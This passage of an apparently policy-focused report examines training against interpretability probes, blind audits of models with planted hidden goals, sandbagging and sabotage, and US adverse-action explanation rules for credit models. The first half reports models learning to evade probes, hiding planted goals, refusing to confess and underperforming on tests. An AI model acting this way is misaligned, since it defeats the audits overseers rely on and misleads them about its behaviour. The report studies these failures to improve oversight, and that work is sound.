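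Frozen probes can also work well, depending on what they read. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own false claims. The probes that graded the corrections read the activations of an unchanged copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore improve its grade only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiment, by contrast, the probes read the activations of the model being trained, which the training procedure could adjust directly.

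With the full system running, the model made 58% fewer false claims. Only about 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which kept it from building on its mistakes, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The probes still worked on the trained model, so Prasad and colleagues could use them to choose the best of 32 proposed corrections.

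The review suggests that honesty was easy to learn here because a model can state what it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. In another experiment, models could earn the reward only through the behavior that the probe was meant to detect, and they learned to evade some types of probe. The difficulty of complying honestly probably matters for companies too. If a developer can fix a fault cheaply, a test for the fault encourages the fix. If the fix would delay a release by six months, the developer is under much more pressure to find another way to pass the test.

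### The dispute over training on internals

Some people think developers should never train on interpretability tools. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most forbidden technique" in March 2025, in an argument that Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on a model's outputs, and to reserve the tools that examine how it produces them for catching misbehavior. He argues that training on a tool teaches the model to defeat it, so developers can no longer rely on the tool where they need it most. Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

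Byrnes thinks they are right about language models, unless interpretability someday becomes so good that a model can't hide bad thoughts from it. But he defends research on a different kind of system, in which beliefs and desires are separate and are learned separately, as he thinks they are in the brain. A reward based on the system's beliefs could then change what it wants without directly changing the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads. He later added that such a system could still deceive by chance in a way the tool doesn't detect, and learn to repeat it.

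Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, wants to go much further than probes. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes examining what a model would learn from each piece of training data and choosing which lessons it keeps. If a text teaches arithmetic in a pirate's voice, a developer might keep the arithmetic and drop the voice. McGrath says that simply blocking the unwanted lesson fails because the model learns it another way. He is looking for methods that don't work against the training process, and he sees using an untouched copy of the model to grade corrections as an early example.

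McGrath accepts that training on interpretability tools could spoil them as an independent check. He suggests training with tools that need little compute, then testing once before release with a different set that is slower and needs more. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model. He also points out that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models store information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. Goodfire is building a commercial platform for this kind of training, so it benefits if people consider the practice safe.

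*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* endorses interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's position that the possible benefits of training against interpretability tools and the risks to those tools are both reasons to run more experiments. Developers already train on imperfect stand-ins for good behavior, such as people's ratings of answers, and a model can learn to give answers that only look good. Training on a signal from inside the model might make this harder. Researchers can use small models to test whether it does more good than harm, without putting a frontier model's safety checks at risk.

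The experiments so far support Nanda's position over a total ban, although the frozen probes failed in the way Mowshowitz predicted. A ban on using such methods in frontier training is easier to defend than a ban on studying them, because a mistake with a frontier model could do far more harm and the evidence that new probes still work comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

Most people who accept such training still want developers to keep some checks separate from it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* recommends keeping some measures that aren't correlated with those used in training, though it notes that this correlation is hard to measure. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a small example, in which researchers trained a model with a probe that detected whether it had relied on a hint, then used a separate behavioral measure to check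 that the improvement wasn't a product of the probe. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would also require companies to publish the version of a model that wasn't trained on interpretability tools, and to run their evaluations on that version.

A regulator could require developers to declare which interpretability tools they used in training or in choosing between model versions. It would then give less weight to results from those tools, and an examiner would know to use different ones.

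### Renewing a regulator's tests

The analogy between a training loop and regulation is loose. In the experiments with an updated probe, the researchers adjusted it after every training step, up to 50 times in a run. Even a rule requiring methods to stay current would probably lead to a review only every year or two, so regulators couldn't steer a model's training as the updated probes did.

Detecting a problem takes much less work. In the harmfulness experiments, one new probe fitted after training was enough, even when the model had learned to satisfy a frozen one. A regulator could keep the same written method for years if someone fits a new probe to each finished model. The cutoff for raising an alarm also needs updating. Wehner and Fritz think that penalizing a model with a frozen probe lowers its scores for toxic and non-toxic text alike. The probe can then still rank examples correctly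 while its old cutoff misses most of the toxic ones. The scores in the tables above measure only ranking, so a monitor with an old cutoff could do far worse than those scores indicate.

An outside evaluator, rather than the developer, should probably fit the new probe. This requires access to the finished model's activations, which companies don't always have to provide. Computing is a smaller obstacle, at least for probes like these, which needed only 1,500 labelled answers.

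Getting labels may be the harder problem. People can read an answer and agree that it is harmful or toxic, and researchers can produce lies by instructing a model to lie. A regulator worried about a hidden goal has no comparable set of examples, because nobody knows which of a frontier model's answers the goal influenced. The exceptions are models in which researchers planted the goal themselves.

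## Blind tests on models with planted behaviours

Planting a behaviour in a model provides a known right answer, which investigators normally lack. In a blind test, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and records what it did. Another team receives the model without the record, investigates for a set time and reports what it found. A referee then compares the report with the record. Some tests also include harmless models, because a team could otherwise succeed by flagging every model.

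A plausible story helps much less in a blind test than it does with an explanation score. The developer in the refusal example could choose prompts on which its account held, and the regulator had nothing to compare the account with. In a blind test, a record of the planted behaviour exists before the investigation starts, so a team that reports a persuasive but wrong answer fails, whatever prompts or diagrams it chooses.

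However, a blind test measures the performance of investigators and their tools, not the safety of the model a company wants to release. Suppose that 10% of new models have a hidden goal, and that a team finds 80% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the team finds nothing in a new model, the chance that it has a hidden goal falls from 10% to about 2%. This reasoning works only if planted goals are about as hard to find as real ones.

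### Human investigators

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a goal in a version of the company's model Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model 52 invented biases of the automated graders that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model to seek high scores by exploiting these biases, and to hide this goal when asked about it.

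Four teams looked for the model's hidden goal. Three had the model's parameters and samples of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed despite a lot of effort. One technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which worked because the model hadn't learned to hide the goal in that role. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with the goal. Since the three successful teams had both the parameters and the data, their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

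*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, set by the UK AI Security Institute. The builders submitted five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, though two of them behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious. To win, the investigators had to estimate the probability that each model was hiding abilities, with at least 90% for the two that were and at most 50% for each harmless one. A referee also had to find their evidence clear enough. The builders couldn't train the models against tools that read activations, so the game represented a case where the developer had kept those tools out of training.

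After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they recommended deploying was one that hid its abilities. Coin tosses would have classified two or three correctly on average. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the investigators classified two correctly. A regulator who had only the first report would have read a confident recommendation to deploy the model that hid its abilities.

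Probes for deception would have improved the first set of answers somewhat. They gave the right signal on one of the two models that hid abilities, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Training on one correct answer worked better because it brought back the hidden abilities in both models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so a better score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been hiding abilities.

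Anthropic got a more encouraging result when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used its output to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

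The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but they were hard to spot among thousands of conversations, and the auditor found them by reading the worst ones. A company that sent a regulator only the averages would have unintentionally left out the decisive evidence. The test was fairly easy, though, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The audit also covered only the models' behavior, not their activations.

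### AI investigators

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI investigators can start again with no memory of it, so researchers can repeat the same investigation many times with different tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator replayed the game from Marks and colleagues and found the goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding the goal. Anthropic developed the investigator on the same model it used for the test, so it may succeed less often on other models.

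In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models so that such comparisons would depend less on a single case. Each model has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted the behaviors with either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as behaving that way, then trained the models not to confess. Before this last step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger of two methods for training models not to confess cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

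An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. The grading was generous, since the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The best tool, which gave the models many pieces of raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The tool required no access to activations.

Interpretability tools had mixed results. On the easiest models, five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with some exceptions. With their help, the investigator identified one model's skepticism of AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1. In a model that faked solutions to programming tests, they revealed features for the format of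 competitive programming problems. The investigator saw this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A regulator who required a sparse-autoencoder report on each of these models would therefore have received some accurate clues, but usually not a better investigation. Rejecting a whole class of tools because of this benchmark would also have been a mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues tried steering, which means altering a model's activations while it answers. Their version, meant to make models more honest, reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%.

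Two months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported a new version that found 83–91% of the behaviors in models whose behaviors were planted using documents, up from 35–39% for the old version. The new version did about as well as the best prompting tool had on these models, which are the easier half of the benchmark. A fixed toolkit can therefore leave out a method shortly before someone makes it work.

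A newer method doesn't need the situation that triggers the behavior. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behavior while letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behavior tends to learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were built on. However, the investigator still has to suspect roughly the right behavior, and the method hasn't yet been compared with others in a realistic audit.

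### Models that explain themselves falsely

If a model will truthfully explain its behaviour, an investigator can just ask it. A tool may then seem to read the model's internals when it has only prompted the model to explain itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated reading internals from eliciting explanations by controlling whether models tell the truth about themselves.

They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. One third learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, one third learned to give false reasons based on facts the rule ignored, and one third learned only to decide. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second AI model then applied the guessed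 rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of those cases in which its prediction matched the small model's decision.

| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
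| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when the explanation was true, but was slightly worse than not asking when it was false. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each input contributed to the decision, was the best of the interpretability tools. It and a simpler method of the same type added about 3–5 points when explanations were missing or false. The other tools gave no reliable benefit. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and had no access to the model's internals scored 76–79%.

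Zhong and colleagues also found that scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether the rule used a given fact. Scores from the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, depended much more on which fact it was. A report could therefore accurately describe how a model represents the car's color without revealing whether color affects the decision.

They proved a limit on what any such tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the investigator has seen, *V* the model's stated reasons, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

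0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The quantity *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator already knows. If *I* is 0, the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. If *I* is 0.005, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. (On this scale, the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69.) The formula gives regulators the right comparison, which is with an investigator who has everything except the tool, but it doesn't give the size of *I* for a real tool.

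Better engineering may not increase these gains much. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the investigator, and the best was only 1–2 points more accurate than relevance patching.

Some of the poor results may be due to the models rather than the tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their training had damaged them. They were worse at ordinary conversation than the original model, and their written reasoning was often easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that regained more of their general ability, although this correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the earlier failures.

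### How the builder affects the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the builder's influence directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come mainly from the training method.

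One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With its help, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly. The rate was 16.3% for models that picked up the quirk secondhand, after Szablewski and colleagues trained them on the first models' outputs. Quirks built into a model's original training, rather than added afterwards, were also among the hardest to find.

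A regulator couldn't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes from one base model to another. The source of the training examples also mattered, even when the quirk and training method were the same.

Whoever builds the test models can therefore make a tool look good or bad. Suppose a regulator approves any tool that finds at least 40% of planted behaviors. The activation oracle would pass on the directly trained models and fail badly on the secondhand ones. A company that builds its own test models could try several training methods, keep the models on which its favorite tool does best, and report the results truthfully. Blinding the investigators doesn't prevent this, because the company has biased the test before they start.

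The choice also affects how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a hidden goal. In the earlier example, where 10% of new models have one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6% if the team detects 41.1% of such goals, but only to about 8.5% if it detects 16.3%. If real goals resemble the secondhand quirks, a regulator that uses the first figure will trust the audit too much.

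The obvious remedy seems to be requiring realistic test models, which would mean measuring realism. Wang and colleagues propose checking whether a test model keeps its original abilities and whether its text and activations still look natural. More realistic models don't make tests consistently harder or easier. Among 19 of the *Lottery* models, those that kept more general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens. But the models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained more realistically were often harder for the activation oracle to read. In a set of medical models with planted biases, whether realism made the test harder or easier depended on the bias. Wang and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law may apply to their measures. A builder could score well on all of them and still choose the training method that suits a particular tool.

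### Blind tests run by a regulator

A regulator would have to keep its test models secret until the test is over. The *AuditBench* models are public, which helps research but also lets a developer tune its investigators to find those 14 behaviors. Anthropic's replay of the earlier game shows how this can happen without bad intent, since erasing an AI investigator's memory doesn't help if the people who design it remember the answers. The regulator would need new models for each round, with new behaviors and new ways of planting them. It could publish the old models afterwards so outsiders could check whether the test was fair.

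The builders should be independent of both the developer and the companies that sell the tools. This is hard to arrange because the most relevant test would plant a behavior in the developer's own frontier model. Anthropic built its saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained them on records of real work inside the company. An outside builder would need similar access. It could use an openly available model instead, but the result might not carry over to the developer's model. As a compromise, outsiders could build the test models on the developer's computers and give the regulator the record of what they planted, with a referee to keep the builders and investigators apart, as in the UK game.

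Regulators should probably test tools on a variety of models rather than set a single standard of realism. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models that were made in several ways, including secondhand ones, and that show the behavior about equally strongly. A regulator should look at the results for each type of model as well as the average. In *AuditBench*, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a model with a real hidden goal would resemble. The tests should also include harmless models, some with odd habits, because the investigators in the UK game made most of their errors on harmless models.

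All this requires many models. If a team finds 8 of 10 planted behaviours, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Taylor and colleagues say they could not estimate how often the methods work because they had only ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of investigators. AI investigators make large tests affordable, but the saboteur test suggests that a human who reads the evidence can do much better than an AI agent alone. The regulator might use AI investigators to compare tools, and fewer games with human investigators to test the whole audit.

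A company could also assign its best people to the test and rush the audits of its real models. To prevent this, the regulator could include test models among the versions the team already audits, without telling the team which they are. Good results would then depend on the effort the team puts into ordinary audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a fall in these results could give the Under Secretary evidence that a verifier's methods had become obsolete.

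Real faults could supplement the planted ones, since no test builder chose how they got into the model. Kane and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Other researchers had discovered this only through a large search for prompts that triggered it. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model learned the false claims 64% as well as it did with all of them. It did not measurably learn angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the earlier search had looked for and not found. A regulator could require developers to keep old versions of their models, and then test whether an approved tool would have found the faults discovered after release.

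## Explanation duties in consumer credit and banking

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Their record shows how firms behave when a law makes them explain their own systems, which rules for frontier models have barely begun to require. Credit decisions are easier to explain than a chatbot, because a credit notice covers one decision about one person, usually based on a table of financial facts. Banks provide a second record, because for almost twenty years regulators have let some of them use their own models to calculate the risk of their loans, and economists have compared the results with the defaults that followed.

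### What lenders must tell the people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. In 1976 Congress also required lenders to give written reasons, in an adverse action notice, to anyone whose application they refuse or whose existing credit they cut back. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, describes the notice's purposes in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Having to explain their decisions should discourage lenders from discriminating, and the reasons should show applicants what to improve and let them correct mistakes.

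Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. This is a fairly strict legal requirement for faithfulness. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the law requires about as much as a feature attribution provides.

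The regulation's sample form lists 23 reasons for denying credit, such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience", and has a space for lenders to write their own, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) notes that the commentary discourages giving more than four reasons because a longer list is unlikely to help. Lenders therefore have to reduce a model with hundreds of inputs to a few short phrases.

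### From a score to four reasons

Consider an invented applicant for a credit card. The lender's model estimates a 16% chance that she will default, and the lender refuses anyone at 10% or above. To find the reasons, the lender uses SHAP, a method borrowed from game theory that treats the inputs as players sharing a payoff. The payoff is the difference between her predicted risk and the average prediction for a comparison group. SHAP reveals her facts to the model one at a time, records how far the prediction moves at each step, and averages the results over every possible order. The score for input *i* is

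φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs other than *i*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in *S* have her values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

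Suppose heavy card use alone adds 2 percentage points of risk and several recent credit applications alone add 1, but together they add 5. If we count card use first, it gets 2 points and the applications get 3. If we count the applications first, they get 1 and card use gets 4. SHAP averages the two orders, giving card use 3 points and the applications 2, which is a reasonable split but only a convention.

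The lender also has to decide how to fill in the facts that SHAP hasn't revealed yet. Drawing them at random from the comparison group can create impossible people, such as someone who has no credit cards but is near the limit on three. Drawing only values that fit the revealed facts avoids this, but then an input the model ignores can get a nonzero SHAP value because it is correlated with one the model uses. Listing that input on the notice would break the rule that reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored.

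Next comes the comparison group. Under the commentary, a lender may compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose the average predicted risk is 6% among all applicants and 9% among those the lender barely approved. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that this model just adds up the effects of its inputs, so the order doesn't matter. The applicant's SHAP scores, in percentage points of risk, might be:

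| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with barely approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Length of credit history | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Time in current job | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Share of total card limit used | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Share of limit used on fullest card | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Number of cards near their limit | 0.8 | 0.7 |
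| Total | 10.0 | 7.0 |

Missed payments score highest in one column and lowest in the other, because people who barely get approved have often missed payments too.

The last three inputs all measure card debt. If the lender treats them as separate reasons, none ranks in the top four in the first column, but if it combines them, card debt becomes the main reason in both columns. The lender can therefore produce four different notices from the same refusal. The last column gives the applicant's predicted risk if she matched the comparison group's average on every reason listed.

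| Comparison group | Card inputs | Four reasons, in order | Risk after fixing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Separate | Missed payments, recent applications, credit history, time in job | 8.9% |
| All applicants | Combined | Card debt, missed payments, recent applications, credit history | 7.3% |
| Barely approved | Separate | Recent applications, credit history, share of total limit used, share used on fullest card | 11.1% |
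| Barely approved | Combined | Card debt, recent applications, credit history, time in job | 9.5% |

An applicant who got the third notice could fix everything on it and still be above the 10% cutoff. The choice also affects whether she finds mistakes in her file. If the missed payments listed there belong to somebody else, a notice that puts them first will probably lead her to check, but two of the four notices don't mention them.

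The lender still has to put the reasons into words. The sample form has suitable phrases for missed payments, recent applications, a short credit history and time in a job, but none for using most of one's card limit. The closest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be false if the model never compares the applicant's debts with her income. The lender then has to write its own phrase, which takes more work than ticking a box.

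The rules and the arithmetic clearly give lenders this freedom. We can only infer whether they use it to pick convenient reasons, because a notice doesn't show which other reasons the lender could have given. Automation probably limits the practice. A large lender produces thousands of notices with one procedure, so it can't easily choose the most convenient method for each applicant. It could still compare several procedures in advance and adopt the one that leads to the fewest disputes.

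### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender has to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

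Circular 2023-03, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), was about the sample form. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the real one. If a lender uses a model and turns someone down because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender thinks of the profession as a sign of future income. A lender that cuts a customer's limit because of where he shops probably can't just write "purchasing history". The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers shopped at places like pawn shops and nightclubs.

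The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created legal uncertainty. Their objection is stronger against the CFPB's examples than against its main point. The commentary already banned ticking the closest reason, almost word for word, but the older text is much less clear about how much detail a lender must give about a customer's shopping.

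Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organization, counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn at once that day. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB explained that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the compliance burden. The bureau was also cutting back its enforcement. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, and it did not specifically criticize either circular.

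The act, Regulation B and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, and the circulars never created legal requirements. A lender that ticks the closest reason, even though it is inaccurate, still breaks the rule, but the CFPB is now less likely to object. State attorneys general and the banking regulators can also enforce the law, and consumers' lawyers can still try to use the withdrawn guidance in court.

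Losing examiners' attention may matter more than losing the texts. In January 2025, a few months before the withdrawal, the CFPB reported that its examiners had told some lenders with complex scoring models to test and validate their methods for selecting the reasons given in notices. Those lenders had apparently been sending notices without adequately checking that the reasons were right. This neglect fits the prediction, and the regulator found it because it looked at how the lenders produced the reasons as well as at the notices.

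The CFPB has since amended Regulation B without changing the notice requirements. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists three subjects in the final rule of April 22, 2026: liability for disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, even if no one intended it. Under the new rule, which took effect on July 21, the act no longer covers disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using the concept and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Accurate reasons are less useful for that purpose, because a notice might show that a model relies on something that mostly affects one ethnic group but would rarely show intent.

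From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct it (Crosman 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Listing all the data leaves a lender less discretion than listing the principal reasons, because the lender doesn't have to rank anything. But a customer who receives hundreds of facts may not know which ones affected the decision.

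### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Even if lenders report reasons honestly, their tools may not find the right ones. The best test of this comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the nonprofit research organization FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. Blattner and Spiess are two of the three economists who worked out when a regulator should prefer targeted explanations.

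The study covered tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and open-source methods. The researchers applied them to credit card models of varying complexity, built from credit bureau data, and judged each tool on fidelity, consistency and usability. For a refusal, fidelity meant that the inputs a tool named drove the model's prediction. The researchers could check this by changing those inputs and rerunning the model. Consistency meant agreement between tools and between models. Usability meant that the output helped a lender meet its legal duties.

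Some of the tools reliably identified inputs that mattered, even for complex models. No tool was best at everything, and different tools could identify different inputs for the same refusal. Some of this disagreement is expected because credit files contain many inputs that measure nearly the same thing, like the three measures of card debt in the invented example. Two tools can pick different ones without either being badly wrong.

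The researchers also tried the tools on fair lending, where the task was to reduce a model's disparities between groups without losing much accuracy. Finding and removing the inputs most responsible for a disparity didn't work well. Automated searches through many alternative models did better. So a faithful explanation of a disparity didn't necessarily lead to a good fix, and a lender could make progress without a detailed one.

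These results are evidence that post-hoc explanations of credit models have some value. More than one explanation can pass a fidelity test, so the results don't contradict Bordt and colleagues, who argued that a lender can choose among several defensible explanations. The companies also took part voluntarily, with reputations to protect, and nobody built a model to fool the tools. The test, which changes inputs and observes the prediction, is similar to the deletion tests that Hsia and colleagues defeated by altering a classifier. A lender could presumably defeat this test the same way.

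### How SHAP became the usual choice

No American law or regulation names SHAP as an approved method. It is popular because its scores add up exactly to the difference that needs explaining, free software computes them quickly for the decision-tree models many lenders prefer, and the result looks like that of the older procedure in the commentary. That procedure, which compares an applicant's points with the average, suited scorecards because a scorecard simply adds up points for each fact about the applicant, so the comparison accurately explains the score. Producing similar-looking numbers for a model with many interactions requires a convention like SHAP's.

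The best figures on SHAP's use come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI, 64% reported using SHAP, and only feature importance, a broader category, was more common, at 72%. SHAP is therefore common enough to call a default, at least in Britain. But 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% a complete one, so many firms have explanation tools without fully understanding their systems. The survey covered all uses of AI, including fraud detection and customer service, so it doesn't establish how many lenders use SHAP to explain refusals. It also doesn't establish that the tools caused or concealed the lack of understanding, which often comes with a model bought from another company.

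Researchers have published SHAP's weaknesses since about 2020, and some practitioners have responded. While Agus Sudjianto was head of model risk at Wells Fargo, he and colleagues published methods and free software for building models that are interpretable without post-hoc explanation. But SHAP was still widely used in 2024, four years after other researchers had shown how to build a biased model that it failed to expose. This is a mild form of the predicted fixed toolkit, in which custom rather than a rule keeps SHAP in use. It might be harder to correct, because regulators have no approved list to remove SHAP from.

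The official commentary is a better example. Skadden observes that it hasn't changed materially in more than 20 years, despite the arrival of AI models. It still describes how to pick reasons by comparing an applicant's points with an average, and the CFPB left it unchanged when it rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026. However, the commentary has always allowed other methods, and it requires accurate reasons whatever technology a lender uses. A lender that follows the old procedure with a new kind of model can't assume that its reasons are accurate.

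### Simpler models and corrected files

The duty to give reasons has also improved some models. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax introduced a neural network for credit scoring in which each input can push the score in only one direction, so more missed payments, for example, can never raise a score. Equifax built in this constraint so that the network could supply the reasons lenders have to give. It changes the model itself, not just the notice. It rules out some strange behavior and makes the reasons easier to check.

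Such constraints need not reduce accuracy much. The same year, the scoring company FICO helped run a contest to explain opaque models of credit risk. A team led by Cynthia Rudin at Duke University instead submitted a transparent model that was about as accurate as an opaque one. The contest used a single dataset with a modest number of inputs, and a lender with richer data might lose more accuracy.

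A rule that pushes lenders toward simple models has a drawback if complex ones are better. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) illustrates the possible scale with a 4% increase at the cutoffs mainstream lenders are likely to use, which at 2023 levels would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. FinRegLab also reports that uncertainty about what regulators expect has affected adoption, particularly at smaller and mid-sized banks. That uncertainty covers compliance and technical questions in general, so the notices account for only part of it.

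Credit reports contain enough errors for applicants to find. The Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 people check their credit reports for a study published in 2012. About one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, and slightly more than one in ten saw their credit score change. The participants checked because researchers asked them to, so the study doesn't measure how many errors people find because of a notice. A specific reason should at least help people know where to look, while a vague one, or one chosen from the wrong comparison group, makes errors harder to find.

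### Validation inside the bank

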